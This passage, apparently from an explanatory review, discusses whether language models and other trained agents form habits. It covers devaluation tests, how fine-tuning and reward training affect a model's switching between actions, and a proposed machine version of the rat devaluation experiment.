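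The experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to devaluation than most experiments on language models, because an action stops being useful and the model has to adjust without feedback. The persistence also looks like a habit as the test defines it. But the experiment changed the instructions, not the value of an outcome the model had worked for. In supervised fine-tuning, the models had learned to copy recorded actions and had never received a reward for taking them.

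The measure would also rise if fine-tuning made the recorded action more likely under any instructions, because it counts how often a model chooses that action under the new ones. And a model may fail to adjust because the new task is too hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that consistent failure on behavioural tests in general may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

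The persistence seems to depend on how developers train a model. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a correct prediction of the recorded action whether the model used the instructions or continued a familiar sequence. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applied when the recorded response became too predictable given the instructions for a similar but different task. The penalty made Qwen3-8B repeat unsuitable actions less often and raised its success on unfamiliar types of tasks by about 5 percentage points.

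The results from o3 and from these smaller models do not contradict each other, since the experimenters changed different things and trained the models differently. Together, the results show that more training neither always increases nor always reduces a language model's flexibility.

### When reward training makes a model switch

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that further rewards do not always make a model more likely to repeat an action that has often succeeded. The effect depends on whether switching to another action is rewarded, and on how often the model already tries that other action.

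In one study, small language models were trained from scratch on text records of nine million simulated games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. In most games, the key works on 80% of attempts and the hammer never works. In a few games, the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", so a failure with the key could mean either bad luck or a changed rule.

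Let *c* be the proportion of games in which the rule has changed. After *k* failures with the key, the probability that the rule has changed in this game is

*b*(*k*) = *c* / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.2<sup>*k*</sup>]

If *c* is 0.05, this probability is 0.21 after one failure and 0.57 after two. A player with time for only one more attempt should try the key again after one failure, because the key has a 0.79 × 0.8 = 63% chance of working and the hammer has 21%. After two failures, the player should switch to the hammer, because the key's chance falls to about 35% and the hammer's rises to 57%.

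The player in the recorded games did not always take the better option. It switched to the hammer with probability *b*(*k*), and the models learned to imitate this closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reward training then changed these figures to 10% and 77%, making the models less likely to switch when the key was the better option and more likely when the hammer was.

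However, none of 90 training runs taught the models to switch when the recorded games seldom showed a player switching in time, with switches after two failures making up at most one in 232 decisions. The models kept earning rewards with the key, and the small probability they gave the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

This is because the training algorithm has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the weights do not change. A group therefore teaches the model to switch only if at least one of its attempts switches and succeeds.

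Suppose the rule has changed in 5% of games, and each attempt at those games has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning. If a training run divides 102,400 attempts into 25,600 groups of four, 1,280 groups will have a changed rule. Each of these has a 1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 7.8% chance of containing a success, so about 99 successful groups are expected. With groups of 256, only 20 groups will have a changed rule, so at most 20 successful groups are expected.

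Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. The chance was one in ten when that number was about 10, and nine in ten when it was about 80. The expected number also predicted that a longer run could learn a switch that had seemed too rare. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs succeeded.

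In most runs with rare switches, a model learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. The models that learned to switch seem to have learned something general, such as trying the other tool after repeated failures. It is unknown whether this would happen in a large model with ordinary pretraining. The models tested had at most 85 million parameters, and the exact threshold applies only to this game and training method.

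### Why a change with feedback is not devaluation

The game changes which tool works, but not the value of getting out of the room. Because the model sees "nothing" after each failed attempt, it could behave well by following a stimulus–response rule: after two failures with the key, use the hammer. It would not need to predict what the hammer will do. Reward training had also given the models practice with changed rules, so this kind of change was already familiar to them.

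Other experiments on artificial agents have the same limitation. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test that gives language models many tools for the same job, then changes which ones work midway without warning. A model that keeps calling broken tools is inflexible, but one that switches may only be reacting to the failed calls.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) comes closer to the experiments on rats. It describes an artificial agent, not a language model, that was trained to press a simulated lever for 100 to 2,000 trials. The lever then stopped producing rewards, and in one version the agent could earn them only by doing something else. The experimenters measured lever pressing 750 trials after this change, which gave even an agent that relied only on cached values plenty of time to correct them. A devaluation test avoids this problem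 by withholding the outcome during the test.

### A devaluation test for machines

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures whether models use their abilities when given a goal. A model could do this well and still keep working for an outcome that had lost its value. Research on goal-directedness in language models often does not test for this.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a test much closer to the one for rats. They want to know whether machines can help explain compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than other people to keep responding for outcomes that had become worthless. This may be because they had unusually strong habits or because they had trouble using their knowledge of what their responses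 produced.

In the proposed experiment, two identical copies of an agent earn rewards by responding to cues, one training briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless. In one version, they set its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. In the other, they tell the agent that the outcome no longer has any value. Finally, they test the original responses without feedback.

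As with rats, persistent responding could have more than one cause. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a test of whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. They also propose silencing the part of the network that links cues directly to responses. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Why the agent keeps responding | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of silencing the link from cue to response |
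|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little difference between brief and long training | Poor | The agent still responds for the worthless outcome |
| Strong habits | The agent persists only after long training | Good | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

The result in the last column resembles the finding that damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum can make a rat sensitive to devaluation again. This result would be positive evidence of habit, which a failed devaluation test does not provide. It would not show whether the habit stored a cached value or only the strength of a repeated action. Schulz and Scheuber set aside the theory that habits come from repetition because, in this experiment, it makes the same predictions as the theory of strong habits.

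No published study appears to have run this experiment on a language model. In the silent version, if the agent could still make its old response while the reward was zero, the training algorithm would weaken that response directly, and the later test would not show whether the agent knew about the outcome. Adams and Dickinson avoided the same problem by removing the lever.

Instead of telling the agent that an outcome has become worthless, an experimenter could give it the outcome for free. But a model that learns only from scores on its own responses might learn nothing from this. It would then keep responding because it did not know the outcome's new value, like Balleine's rats that had never tasted the food in their new state. Telling the agent about the change avoids this problem, as long as the experimenters check that it has understood.

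Telling a language model that an outcome has lost its value creates another difficulty, because its training text probably includes descriptions of habits and devaluation experiments. The model might persist after long training because subjects in those descriptions usually do. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving a written account of the training to a copy that has not had it, then testing that copy in the same way. If the copy also persists, the experiment cannot show that the training itself produced a habit. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none of those using machines trained on text had ruled out this kind of explanation.

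Silencing part of the network avoids the problem because it changes the model's internal activity while leaving the input text the same. But it requires researchers to find separate parts for habitual and goal-directed control, and a language model may not have them. If researchers cannot separate the two, they would have to rely on the model's behaviour, and only on results that other language models could not have predicted from a description of the experiment.
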